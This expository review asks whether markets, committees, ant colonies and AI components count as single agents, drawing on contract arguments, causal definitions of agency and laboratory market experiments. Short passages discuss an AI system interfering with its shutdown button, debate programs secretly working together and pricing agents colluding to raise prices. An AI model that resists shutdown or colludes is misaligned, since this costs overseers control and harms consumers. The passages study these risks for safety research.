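David would refuse the simple contract because he would lose too much anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the pair draw lots, when they sign the contract, to decide whether David keeps his veto. In the third row, the pair eats as much anchovy on average as it did without a contract, and pepperoni in effect replaces the 20 mushroom pizzas, so both expect to gain. The pair's choices fit a utility function whichever way the draw goes, since anchovy and pepperoni can have the same utility if David keeps his veto.

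The contract has to be binding, because whoever is unlucky in the draw would want to cancel it. If David keeps his veto, John ends up with 80, less than the 100 he would have had with no contract. If David loses it, David ends up with 180 instead of 200.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise from the example. Suppose a system prefers B to A but has no preference between A and C or between B and C. It can add the missing preferences at random, with probabilities chosen so that it gets C as often as before, B more often and A less often. If no such trio of options exists, the unranked options can be grouped into ties, and the system already fits a utility function. A system therefore has a reason to change its preferences unless they fit a utility function, as long as its members can sign any contract they like and bargaining doesn't break down.

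In the pepper market, such a contract might have Alice and Bob divide whatever they jointly own so as to maximise the sum of their utilities. Alice then always gets two thirds of the peppers and a third of the mushrooms. Apart from a constant, their combined utility is 1.5 ln P + 1.5 ln M, where P and M are the totals. This utility function over totals ranks A and B equally. If the contract gave Alice's utility more weight, the function would rank B above A. A trader who owned nearly everything would sign only if the weights reflected that, much as Negishi's weights do. Ownership at the time of signing would then determine the market's utility function, which later changes in wealth would not affect.

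This led Wentworth and Lorell to ask economists who deny that real markets have a representative agent why they aren't rich. If there is no such agent, they argued, some contract would benefit everyone involved, and whoever arranged it could take a share of the gain.

### Gaps in the contract argument

Wentworth and Lorell described their argument as a sketch and listed several problems with it.

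- **Instrumental value.** A pizza may be worth having because someone will exchange it for a better one. If many vegetarians want to swap sausage for mushroom, John and David should sometimes trade down to mushroom. The argument then has to use each pizza's value at a particular time, which changes as chances to trade run out or as the pair learns more about the vegetarians.
- **Short-sighted trading.** John and David look only at the next pizza when they trade, but they think far ahead when they sign the contract. That makes sense if a designer or natural selection sets the preferences of a short-sighted system, and less sense if the same people do both.
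- **Differing beliefs.** If John expects many offers of anchovy and David expects few, there may be no odds for the draw that suit both. They might use bets or insurance instead, but Wentworth and Lorell did not work this out.

Commenters raised practical difficulties. Contracts cost money to write and enforce, and traders conceal what things are worth to them. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens. Another commenter pointed out that some trades can't be reversed. For example, John won't agree to die in return for a favour later.

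These difficulties weaken the economists' challenge. A contract may go unsigned because arranging it would cost more than it would bring in, and this can happen in a market with no representative agent.

### Looking ahead instead of completing preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in the comments that incomplete preferences lead to dominated choices only under the veto rule, which makes a system consider only the next trade. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which a system rejects a series of trades if another available series would end at least as well by all the system's utility functions and better by at least one. The system may choose freely among the remaining series.

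Suppose a system that follows this rule holds a mushroom pizza. It knows it can swap the pizza for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The rule doesn't allow it to keep the mushroom, because pepperoni is better by both utility functions. The system accepts the anchovy and may then keep it or swap it for pepperoni. It never ends up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, even though it has not ranked anchovy against pepperoni.

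Thornley also argued that the Caprice Rule protects a system that can see the later trades, while a system that can't see them never learns that it missed the pepperoni and so has no reason to change its preferences. A far-sighted designer might still change them, but then the designer's reasons would explain the change. Wentworth answered that a system can think ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley replied that such a system can assign probabilities to the offers and compare gambles instead of pizzas.

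Philosophers disagree about how to compare gambles when preferences are incomplete. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) defends the principle that a person must prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of outcomes they prefer. The rival principle, Statewise Maximality, allows a person to choose a gamble that is guaranteed not to give an outcome they like less than the alternative would.

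Stochastic Dominance and Statewise Maximality conflict in the draw between John and David. Without the contract, a random evening brings mushroom with probability 1/4 and anchovy with probability 3/4. With it, the probabilities are 1/4 for pepperoni and 3/4 for anchovy, so Stochastic Dominance favours the contract. But the contract never turns mushroom into pepperoni on any single evening. It turns mushroom into anchovy or anchovy into pepperoni, and the pair doesn't rank anchovy against either of the others. Under Statewise Maximality, a single agent with these preferences could therefore reject the contract. Two separate people would still sign it, since each expects more utility from it. The argument for contracts is therefore stronger for markets and committees than for a single mind with incomplete preferences.

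*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns the idea of looking ahead into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The system considers whole plans and rules out any that are worse than another available plan. Among the remaining plans, it avoids any that are worse than one it could have chosen earlier. For example, if it turned down pepperoni to get anchovy, it will not later swap the anchovy for mushroom. Petersen proves that a system following this rule can't be forced into a money pump and never knowingly accepts a certain loss or passes up a certain gain. The proofs cover choices under both certainty and uncertainty, provided that the system knows which choices and chance events may lie ahead.

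Petersen also asked whether following the rule would fill in the system's preferences over time. If the system meets unforeseen choices but no new outcomes, its preferences stay just as incomplete. New outcomes can sometimes force it to choose one unranked option over another. But if the outcomes fall into three groups, with each outcome comparable to all the others in its group and to none outside it, the rule always leaves the system free to choose between at least three outcomes. This result assumes that no chance events occur along the way.

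Wentworth objected that the system picks a plan at the start and afterwards behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show it prefers hay. If it faced the same choice again, it might go to the water.

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen added that a single agent with incomplete preferences differs from a group of subagents, and that collusion between the subagents looks like the main obstacle to building such an agent out of a group. This limits what the theorems show about markets. They show that a system can leave its preferences incomplete without losing by it, but Alice and Bob each have complete preferences and can gain from a private deal, which Petersen's rule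 does nothing to prevent.

### Real markets and groups of AI systems

The pepper market shows that a market can have no money pumps and still lack a utility function over its totals. The contract argument shows that traders who can easily make binding agreements, and who hold similar beliefs, have an incentive to give it one. Neither side has tested how close real markets come to having one. Wentworth wrote in a comment that he would like to know whether competition has already produced the necessary trades. He also thinks real markets are only approximately inexploitable, since the trading firm Renaissance makes far more than its staff and capital could earn elsewhere.

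Insurance, futures and loans already let people trade across time and across uncertain outcomes, as John and David do. But few people sign contracts that fix how a whole market will share its goods after any change in ownership, and a trader who had grown rich would have good reason to break one. A large market would need such promises from millions of people, many of whom will never meet.

The dispute bears on an argument, set out in Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, that we should expect advanced AI systems to behave as if they maximised expected utility. Thornley had proposed that incomplete preferences could make an AI system safer to shut down. Such a system would have no preference between its shutdown button being pressed and not being pressed, so it would not spend resources to cause or prevent the press. If it later completed its preferences, it might start to do so.

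Wentworth pictured Thornley's design as two subagents, one that wants the button pressed and one that doesn't. The two could trade, so that the system causes the press when that is especially valuable to the first and prevents it when that is especially valuable to the second. Petersen replied that Thornley's full proposal has further conditions meant to rule out interference with the button, and that he had not yet worked out how his own rule would combine with them.

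Nobody in this exchange tested AI systems, so its conclusions about them are conditional. If a group's members can make binding commitments, predict one another and agree on a fair split, Soares's argument gives a good reason to expect the group to act more like a single agent than a human market does. The argument does not show that a group of weak members will develop those abilities as the group becomes more capable. This was Wentworth's main remaining disagreement with Soares, because a mind that begins as a market of weak parts need not make those parts better negotiators.

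## A causal test for when a group is one agent

The dispute about contracts depends on what traders would do in situations that nobody has set up. An experimenter can study agency more directly by changing the world around a system and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

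Suppose a bakery chain can bake a loaf for $1. It would sell 200 loaves a day if they were free and loses 40 sales for each dollar it charges, so its profit is highest at $3. If it lost 50 sales for each dollar, the best price would be $2.50. By this definition, the chain is an agent if it would cut its price to $2.50 on learning of the change, but not if it charges $3 out of habit, even while $3 is the best price. Kenton and colleagues think this improves on Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, which considers only what a system actually did and could therefore wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

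### Finding a goal by experiment

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse on the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30.

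The method separates events, such as where the mouse ends up, from the rules behind them, such as how slippery the ice is. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse can learn this over many trials, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. The experimenter can't learn anything about agency by moving the cheese once after the mouse has settled on a habit, because the mouse has no chance to adapt.

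The mouse will also respond to changes in the ice, but that doesn't mean it cares where it stands. To test whether it does, the experimenter can make the cheese equally likely to appear wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. One could do the same with the bakery chain by guaranteeing it a fixed profit. If it still adjusts its prices to keep sales up, it wants sales for their own sake, perhaps because the manager's bonus depends on them.

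Kenton and colleagues proved that, under strong assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies the agents in a system and each agent's decisions and goals. They assumed that every agent chooses its best policy in every situation, and that the experimenter can change every rule in a way that the agents find out about.

### Markets and colonies under this definition

A simple price rule fails the test. Suppose the price of flour rises whenever there is a shortage. In the market where the baker and the fishmonger wanted flour and fish in fixed proportions, a higher price made the shortage grow. Someone who knew this and wanted to end the shortage would cut the price, but the rule keeps raising it. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat connected to a heater that now cools the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent. The baker and the fishmonger do adapt,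 so this market contains two agents but is not itself an agent.

Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because designers who knew about the heater would have built a different thermostat. An exchange together with its managers might also count as an agent if the managers rewrite trading rules that work badly, but most markets have no designer.

For an ant colony, natural selection takes the designer's place. If strong scent began to lead ants into a spider's web, colonies that followed the scent rule would keep losing workers, and over many generations colonies with a different rule would leave more daughter colonies. In the comments on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), a forum post that summarises the paper, Ryan Carey asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper,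 answered that the ant inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He thought that an ant would probably not be a "proper" agent, one that can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

*Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, treats adaptation as a matter of degree and speed. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. The paper counts football teams and governments as agents, and a firm that changes its prices within a week fits easily among them. An ant colony fits less well, because adaptation over thousands of years happens across a line of colonies, and no single colony lives that long.

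The procedure can also miscount agents. It assigns decisions to one agent when they serve the same goal, so it counts a human and a robot that share a goal as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. For the same reason, it would count worker ants that all served the colony's reproduction as one agent, however badly they coordinated.

### Replacing a group with one decision-maker

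In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat a group as a collective agent when describing it as one rational, goal-directed agent correctly predicts what it does. This turns the intentional stance into something one can calculate.

The test starts with a causal game, a diagram of causes and effects in which some of the variables are decisions by individual agents with their own utility functions. The next step is to write a simpler model in which one decision-maker replaces the group. Each variable in the simple model stands for one or more variables in the detailed model, with no overlap. One rule translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, such as a thousand votes into one national policy. Another translates interventions, which are deliberate changes to the rules or preferences in a model. For example, "forty citizens lose some of their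 taste for driving" might become "the country loses a little of its taste for driving".

The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if both routes lead to the same place:

outcomes of the detailed model after a change, translated = outcomes of the simple model after the translated change

This has to hold for every change the translation covers, and also when nobody changes anything. If the outcomes are random, their probabilities have to match. The group is a collective agent if the simple model passes and its single decision-maker responds rationally to some utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly take "rationally" to mean choosing a best response, the policy with the highest expected utility given what everything else in the model is doing.

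### Empty goals and fixed parts

"Some utility function" is too permissive, because it allows a constant function, which gives every outcome the same number. Every choice then has the highest possible utility, so anything, including the rock in the pipe, chooses rationally, and describing it this way doesn't help predict what it will do.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two situations. This excludes the rock, which behaves the same way whatever happens around it, but it still allows constant utility functions. For example, the flow from a garden tap for a given turn of the handle changes whenever the town alters the water pressure. If a modeller treats the pressure as one of the background rules and gives the tap a constant utility function, the tap meets the definition. Meeting the requirement shows that a system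 responds to something, but one still has to find a goal that predicts how it responds.

They also proved that a supposed collective agent is not a non-trivial agent if each of its parts follows a rule that stays the same whatever else changes in the model. The proof assumes that every change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and that the translation between them does not lump together different inputs to the supposed agent's decision.

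If each ant follows a fixed scent rule, the proposition implies that the colony is not a non-trivial agent. The condition about inputs matters because an observer could otherwise mistake a change in the ants' inputs for adaptation by the colony. Suppose ants ignore weak scent and follow strong scent, but the simple model records only whether there is any scent. If strong scent becomes more common, the colony will seem to have changed its policy towards scent, although no ant has changed its rule.

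Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could help show that AI programs set to argue against each other are not secretly working together. This proposition does not cover programs that adapt to each other, so ruling out secret cooperation among them would take a stronger one.

### The actor and the critic

Their clearest example of a collective agent is a common type of AI program that is trained by reward and has two parts. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and its utility is higher the closer its prediction is to the actual reward. The actor chooses an action, and its utility is the reward the critic predicts for that action. Neither part aims at a high reward, and the critic does just as well by correctly predicting a low one.

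Suppose a delivery robot trained in this way can take the hill road, where its probability of arriving on time is 0.2, or the valley road, where it is 0.7. The robot earns a reward with probability 0.9 if it is on time and 0.1 if it is late. An accurate critic scores the hill road at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and the valley road at 0.66, so the actor takes the valley road. If the owner swaps the two reward probabilities so that lateness is rewarded more often, the scores become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor takes the hill road. A single agent that wanted reward would also take the valley road in the first case and the hill road in the second.

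Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that one could describe the actor and critic as one agent. They also showed that someone who models only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that, whatever the probabilities, the single-agent model is a valid abstraction under changes to the roads, the rewards and the actor's choice. But that model has no counterpart to the critic, so it can't predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic's scores. Similarly, a model of a firm as a single profit-seeker would miss the effect of a competitor bribing one of its managers.

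### Five countries that vote on pollution

Most groups will fit a single-agent model only roughly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well one fits. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country choosing its level of pollution by vote. If a country emits q and the whole world emits Q, a citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

She therefore gains from her own country's pollution, up to a point, and loses from the world's. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. Each intervention lowers some citizens' a, as a tax or a campaign might. The detailed model then computes an equilibrium among the votes of all 1,000 citizens.

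The simple model has five countries as players, and their utility functions all have the same form. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, and tested it on 500 new ones. For comparison, a baseline always predicted the pollution levels that occur without any intervention. The errors below are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

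| Voting rule | Error of the five-country model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make it best for them to report honestly, and the country picks the level that gives its citizens the highest total utility. This total has the same form as each citizen's utility, so each country is exactly an agent, and the small error comes from the network's imperfect learning. Under median voting, nothing guarantees in advance that a country will act like a single agent with this kind of utility function, so the low error is more informative.

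Under the last rule, one citizen drawn at random decides for each country. The ratio of a to b, which largely determines how much pollution a citizen wants, can be almost three and a half times as high for one citizen as for another. The interventions lower a by at most 0.1, from starting values between 0.35 and 0.65, so the draw usually matters more than the intervention. The network is given the changes in everyone's preferences but not who will be drawn. In any one round, each country consistently pursues the drawn citizen's goals, but it has no stable goals that one could work out from its citizens' preferences.

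The baseline is a weak comparison because it ignores the interventions. A network trained to predict pollution directly, without modelling countries' goals, might have done as well as the five-country model. The simulation therefore shows that a model treating countries as agents can predict well under some voting rules, but not that it predicts better than other descriptions would. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and put simplicity ahead of realism.

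### What a test on a real group would need

Whether a group counts as one agent depends partly on what the modeller means by rational. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of two agents who each choose 0 or 1 and share a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. The pair is therefore not a collective agent when each member makes a best response to the other, even though they want the same thing. If each instead assumes the other will adapt, both choose 1 and the pair qualifies.

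Modellers also have a lot of freedom in how they translate interventions. In the baker and the fishmonger's first market, one shopper could match their combined purchases as long as each owned the same fraction of the flour as of the fish, but her taste for flour had to grow with the baker's share of the wealth. If a modeller may translate "wealth moves to the baker" as "the shopper comes to like flour more", the model predicts the market's purchases correctly and the market passes the test. If the shopper's tastes must stay the same when only wealth moves, the market fails. Jørgensen and colleagues leave such restrictions on translation to the context.

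Even a perfect match in behaviour would not show that a country has beliefs in Velasquez's sense, or the separate states for beliefs and desires that List requires.

No one appears to have run either test on a real market, firm or colony. Carey doubted that one could apply Kenton and colleagues' definition to a physical system without first deciding, perhaps arbitrarily, which of the system's features make up its policy. Everitt replied that this choice comes naturally when a situation repeats, though he valued the work mainly for clarifying concepts. Kenton and colleagues' procedure also requires the experimenter to change one variable while holding all the others fixed, which nobody can do in an economy. With 1,000 variables, there are about a million ordered pairs to check.

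Jørgensen and colleagues' approach is more practical, because an experimenter could check the single-agent model against the group's own behaviour. For a colony, the experimenter might assume that it maximises food gathered per hour, vary the path lengths and the richness of the food over many trials, and fit the model to half of them. The model's predictions for the other half could then be compared with those of the scent rule, which is a much stronger comparison than a baseline of no change. Firms are harder to test this way, because an experimenter can rarely change a firm's costs or customers hundreds of times. Markets are easier to test in a laboratory, where the experimenter can assign each trader's goods and tastes and change them between rounds.

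## Laboratory markets with human and simulated traders

An experimenter who assigns the goods and preferences in a market knows which price economic theory predicts, so she can check whether the market reaches that price and why. The economist Vernon Smith began running such markets with classes of students in 1955, and *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith 1962) describes ten of them.

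Smith gave each buyer a card showing the most she could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card showing the least he could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. A buyer's profit was the amount on her card minus the price she paid, and a seller's was the price minus the amount on his card. For five to ten minutes, any buyer could call out a bid, any seller could call out an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept. Economists call this a double auction because both sides name prices. A buyer and seller who agreed on a price dropped out until the next period, when everyone started again with the same cards.

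In the first market, the eleven buyers' cards ran from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and the eleven sellers' cards had the same numbers. At $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so theory predicts six trades at that price. The cards don't force this result. The $3.25 buyer could buy from the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller and so on, which would make eleven trades at eleven prices, with no profit for anyone. The students did much better than that:

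| Period | Trades (theory: 6) | Average price (theory: $2.00) | Spread of prices around $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 5 | $1.86 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 5 | $2.02 | 5.2% |
| 4 | 7 | $2.03 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% |

Prices moved strongly towards the predicted level in eight of the ten markets. This illustrates Hayek's claim about tin on a small scale, since the price came to reflect 22 cards even though each trader had seen only one.

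One of the two exceptions was a market in which only sellers could name prices, as in most shops. In the first period, five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80 before seeing the price fall to $2.00. They then refused high offers, and the average price stayed below the predicted $2.25 for the next three periods. When Smith let buyers call out bids too, prices moved towards equilibrium at once. He ran this comparison only once and thought it needed repeating.

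Smith also found a quantity that his markets seemed to minimise. It is the total profit that all buyers and sellers would like to make at a given price, whether or not they can all find partners. In the first market, the total is $7.50 at a price of $2.00. At $2.50 it is $8.50, because eight sellers now want to sell and only four buyers want to buy. The total is lowest at equilibrium, and Smith found that its excess over this minimum predicted price changes better than the size of the shortage or surplus did. He wrote that this made the invisible hand "more teleological", meaning more like something with a purpose. But he also compared the market to an electrical circuit, in which the current divides among the wires in the way that produces the least heat, and few people would conclude from this that a circuit wants to save energy.

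### Traders that bid at random

Smith's students were trying to make a profit, so their intelligence might explain the result. Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a double auction with "zero-intelligence" programs, which submitted random bids and offers and learned nothing. The programs could make any trade in one version, but in the other Gode and Sunder banned trades at a loss, so a buyer's program never bid more than the good was worth to it and a seller's program never asked for less than its cost.

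They judged the markets by allocative efficiency, the traders' total profit as a share of the maximum possible. In Smith's first market the maximum is $7.50, which is the sum of the six highest buyers' cards ($15.75) minus the sum of the six lowest sellers' cards ($8.25). If all eleven buyers and all eleven sellers trade, the total profit is zero however they pair up, because each side's cards add up to $22.00. Programs that accept losses can easily produce this result.

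Barring the programs from trading at a loss was enough to bring efficiency close to 100 per cent. Gode and Sunder also ran the auctions with people, who were graduate business students according to a survey by Ladley. By the end of a trading period, the restricted programs' prices were almost as close to equilibrium as the students' prices.

Smith's cards help explain why. Suppose each buyer's program bids a random amount between zero and the value on its card. The program with the $3.25 card bids more than $2.00 about 38 per cent of the time, the one with the $2.25 card 11 per cent of the time, and the one with the $1.75 card never. The buyers with the most to gain from trading therefore tend to trade first, and those who should stay out usually find no seller.

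Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction and does not depend on the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (1997), they again attributed efficiency to rules that an outsider can observe, provided that traders follow them. If they are right, an efficient outcome is weak evidence that the traders are intelligent, and even weaker evidence that the market itself is intelligent.

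However, the ban on losses is an odd market rule, because an auctioneer can check whether a buyer has enough money but not whether a sack of flour is worth the price to her. In a real market the buyer has to enforce the ban herself, which means knowing what she wants and what it is worth to her. So some of the intelligence that seems to come from the rules still has to come from the traders.

Whether a market needs intelligent traders to be efficient also depends on how the auction treats bids and offers after a trade. Gode and Sunder's auction cancelled all the other bids and offers after each trade, and the programs drew new ones, which is called resampling. If bids stand instead, a program with a $3.25 card that happens to bid ten cents is stuck with that bid and may miss its chance to trade. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that the ban on losses is no longer enough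 for efficiency without resampling. It also found that learning by the traders greatly improves efficiency without resampling and slightly reduces it with resampling.

### Efficient trades at the wrong price

In *Zero is Not Enough* (1997), Cliff and Bruten objected that random traders reach the equilibrium price only in some markets. Supply and demand were symmetrical in Smith's first market, but when they are not, the average price can be far from equilibrium, and one can predict the gap from the probabilities alone.

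For example, suppose five buyers each value a loaf at $3 and ten sellers can each bake one for $1. Sellers outnumber buyers, so competition should push the price down to $1. Suppose instead that buyers bid at random between $0 and $3 and sellers ask at random between $1 and $3. Bids and asks are paired one at a time, and each pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is higher. The average price is then $2. Efficiency can still be 100 per cent, because total profit doesn't depend on which sellers trade or how a buyer and seller split the gain.

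People come closer than random programs to the predicted price in a market like this. In one of Smith's markets, every seller had a card for $3.10. Prices at first settled about 20 cents too high, because sellers saw no point in trading for no profit. When he repeated the experiment with real money, including about five cents for each period in which a trader made a deal, every trade in the third period was at $3.10. Random programs could not do this, because their offers would remain scattered above $3.10 however long they traded. Cliff and Bruten's program, which adapts to what happens in the market, did better than the random ones.

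Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, accepts that differences in traders' intelligence affect some market outcomes but have little effect on others. On this evidence, efficiency in a double auction is fairly robust to these differences, while the price is more sensitive.

More capable traders can also move prices away from the competitive level. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey, describes repeated games in which AI programs set prices for competing sellers. Independent programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, both in experiments and in real markets. One proposed explanation is that the programs stop trying alternatives too soon and so never discover that undercutting would be profitable. Smith's conclusion that markets tend towards equilibrium applied only where the experimenter could prevent collusion and make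 every bid and offer public.

### Prices that never settle

Smith's markets each had a single good. In 1960, the economist Herbert Scarf described an economy with three goods in which the usual rule for changing prices never leads to equilibrium. Goeree and Lindsay, in *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, explain it with apples, bananas and coconuts. One person starts with an apple and wants equal amounts of apples and bananas, so an extra apple without a banana is worth nothing to her. A second starts with a banana and wants equal amounts of bananas and coconuts, and a third starts with a coconut and wants equal amounts of coconuts and apples.

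If all three fruits have the same price, each person sells half of what they have, and supply matches demand. At any other prices, the rule raises the price of a fruit in proportion to the shortage and lowers it in proportion to the surplus. Let a and b be the prices of an apple and a banana, measured in coconuts. Then:

rate of change of a = 1 ÷ (1 + a) − b ÷ (a + b)

rate of change of b = a ÷ (a + b) − 1 ÷ (1 + b)

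In each line, the first term is the amount one person wants to buy and the second is the amount another wants to sell. Suppose an apple costs one coconut and a banana costs half a coconut. The apple's owner sells a third of her apple to buy two thirds of a banana, which matches the two thirds of an apple she keeps. The coconut's owner wants half an apple, but only a third is on sale, so the price of apples rises even though it was already at its equilibrium level.

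The equations simplify to a pattern. Apples rise in price whenever a banana costs less than a coconut, and fall whenever it costs more. Bananas rise whenever an apple costs more than a coconut, and fall whenever it costs less. The prices therefore chase each other in a circle:

| Price of an apple | Price of a banana | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | Apples rise |
| 1.61 | 1.00 | Bananas rise |
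| 1.00 | 1.61 | Apples fall |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | Bananas fall, back to the first row |

Goeree and Lindsay prove that the cycle never ends. Their proof uses a quantity that stays constant throughout the cycle, a × b × exp(1 − a²/2 − b²/2). It equals 1 at equilibrium and about 0.73 on this cycle, so the prices can never reach equilibrium.

The theory assumes that nobody trades until prices balance supply and demand, but people in a double auction trade at whatever price they can get, so it was uncertain whether real traders would produce the cycle. Anderson, Plott and colleagues (2004), in *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, tested this with double auctions. When the theory predicted a cycle, the average price in each period cycled in the predicted direction, and when it predicted convergence, prices converged. Whether prices cycle or converge can depend on who starts with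 which goods, even if the totals are the same, so the hidden state of a market can determine whether it settles.

Goeree and Lindsay repeated the experiment with six groups of 15 people, who each traded for 15 paid periods. Prices cycled in every group. Across the groups, the estimated drift was slightly away from equilibrium but not statistically significant.

Six other groups then received the same goods and tastes but traded under a different rule. Each trader submitted a list of how much they would buy at various prices, and a computer calculated the prices at which supply would match demand for every good. The cycles disappeared, and the average prices were 40.6 and 22.2 units of cash, compared with equilibrium prices of 40 and 20.

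### What a cycle does to the definitions

A market that cycles is a problem for any definition that requires a system to converge on a target, as Flint's does. The equilibrium can't be the target, because prices never approach it. The cycle can't be the target either, because disturbed prices move to another cycle and stay there, like the satellite that stays in its new orbit after a nudge. All the possible cycles together include every combination of prices, so counting them all as the target would make it no smaller than the basin of attraction.

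In Smith's markets, "the market wants supply to match demand" and "prices rise when there is a shortage" both predict that the price will go to $2.00. In Scarf's economy, the first predicts that prices will settle, and the second correctly predicts that they will not. Someone who had seen only Smith's markets could reasonably have attributed a goal to them, but the price rule explains both kinds of market without a goal.

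Even a poor chess player sometimes changes her approach when she keeps losing, but the groups in the double auction were still cycling after 15 periods. This makes it harder to say, as a defender of market agency could, that Scarf's market has the goal and is bad at reaching it, as a person can be bad at chess. In the market that did settle, a computer collected everyone's lists and set prices for all of them. This is a decision procedure for the whole group, and it makes that market less leaderless than a double auction.

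### What the laboratory leaves out

These experiments are good evidence about causes. Goeree and Lindsay changed the rules of trade but kept the goods and tastes the same, so the change in rules very likely explains why the cycles disappeared.

But Smith, like Goeree and Lindsay, gave every trader fresh goods at the start of each period. Someone who traded badly in one period started the next one just as rich, whereas in an ordinary market losses carry over. According to the theorems on representative agents, shifts in wealth are the main reason a market's apparent preferences change, and these experiments largely remove those shifts.

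Smith also kept tastes constant for several periods at a time, and he acknowledged that real markets are unlikely to stay the same for so long. He did test single changes, such as giving one group of buyers cards with higher maximum prices. This raised the predicted price from about $3.13 to $3.45. The average price jumped to $3.68 in the next period and fell to $3.52 in the one after.

Markets that adjust slowly would have more trouble if tastes kept changing. In one of Smith's markets the predicted price was $3.40, and the average prices over six periods were $2.12, $2.91, $3.23, $3.32, $3.33 and $3.34. If he had dealt new cards after every second period, the price would still have been about 50 cents below the predicted price when the prediction changed. Someone who saw only the prices would have found it hard to tell whether the market was moving toward a particular price, or which one.

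## Experiments on choice in ant colonies and honeybee swarms

Experimenters assign preferences to the traders in a laboratory market, but ants already have their own. A biologist can find out what a colony prefers by offering it two options and then changing them. Many of these experiments use *Temnothorax*, a genus of small ants that live in cavities such as hollow acorns. A whole colony fits in a covered petri dish and starts looking for a new home soon after someone removes the roof of its nest.

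### How a colony chooses a nest

Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, describe how *Temnothorax* ants move to a new nest. Scouts inspect nearby cavities for brightness, size and entrance width. A scout that accepts a site leads a nestmate to it, a behavior called tandem running, and scouts usually start recruiting sooner for better sites. Once the number of ants at a site passes a threshold called a quorum, recruiters generally stop leading nestmates and start carrying the rest of the colony, including the queen and brood.

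Suppose a good site and a poor site start with one scout each, and the number of ants doubles every 5 minutes at the good site and every 10 minutes at the poor one. After 20 minutes, the good site has 16 ants and the poor one has 4. If the quorum is 10, ants start carrying nestmates to the good site, although no ant has visited both. In ASU News' *Ants compete, recruit to identify best colony*, Stephen Pratt, a biologist who studies these ants, compares the process to a snowball.

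A colony may be able to choose the better site without its ants grading the sites. In *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017) propose that each ant only accepts or rejects an option, and that ants differ in how good an option must be before they accept it. If ten ants have thresholds from 1 to 10, seven will accept a site of quality 7 and four will accept a site of quality 4, so the better site wins a majority. Colonies of the ant *Myrmica kotokui* preferred the better of two options, and their workers' thresholds varied.

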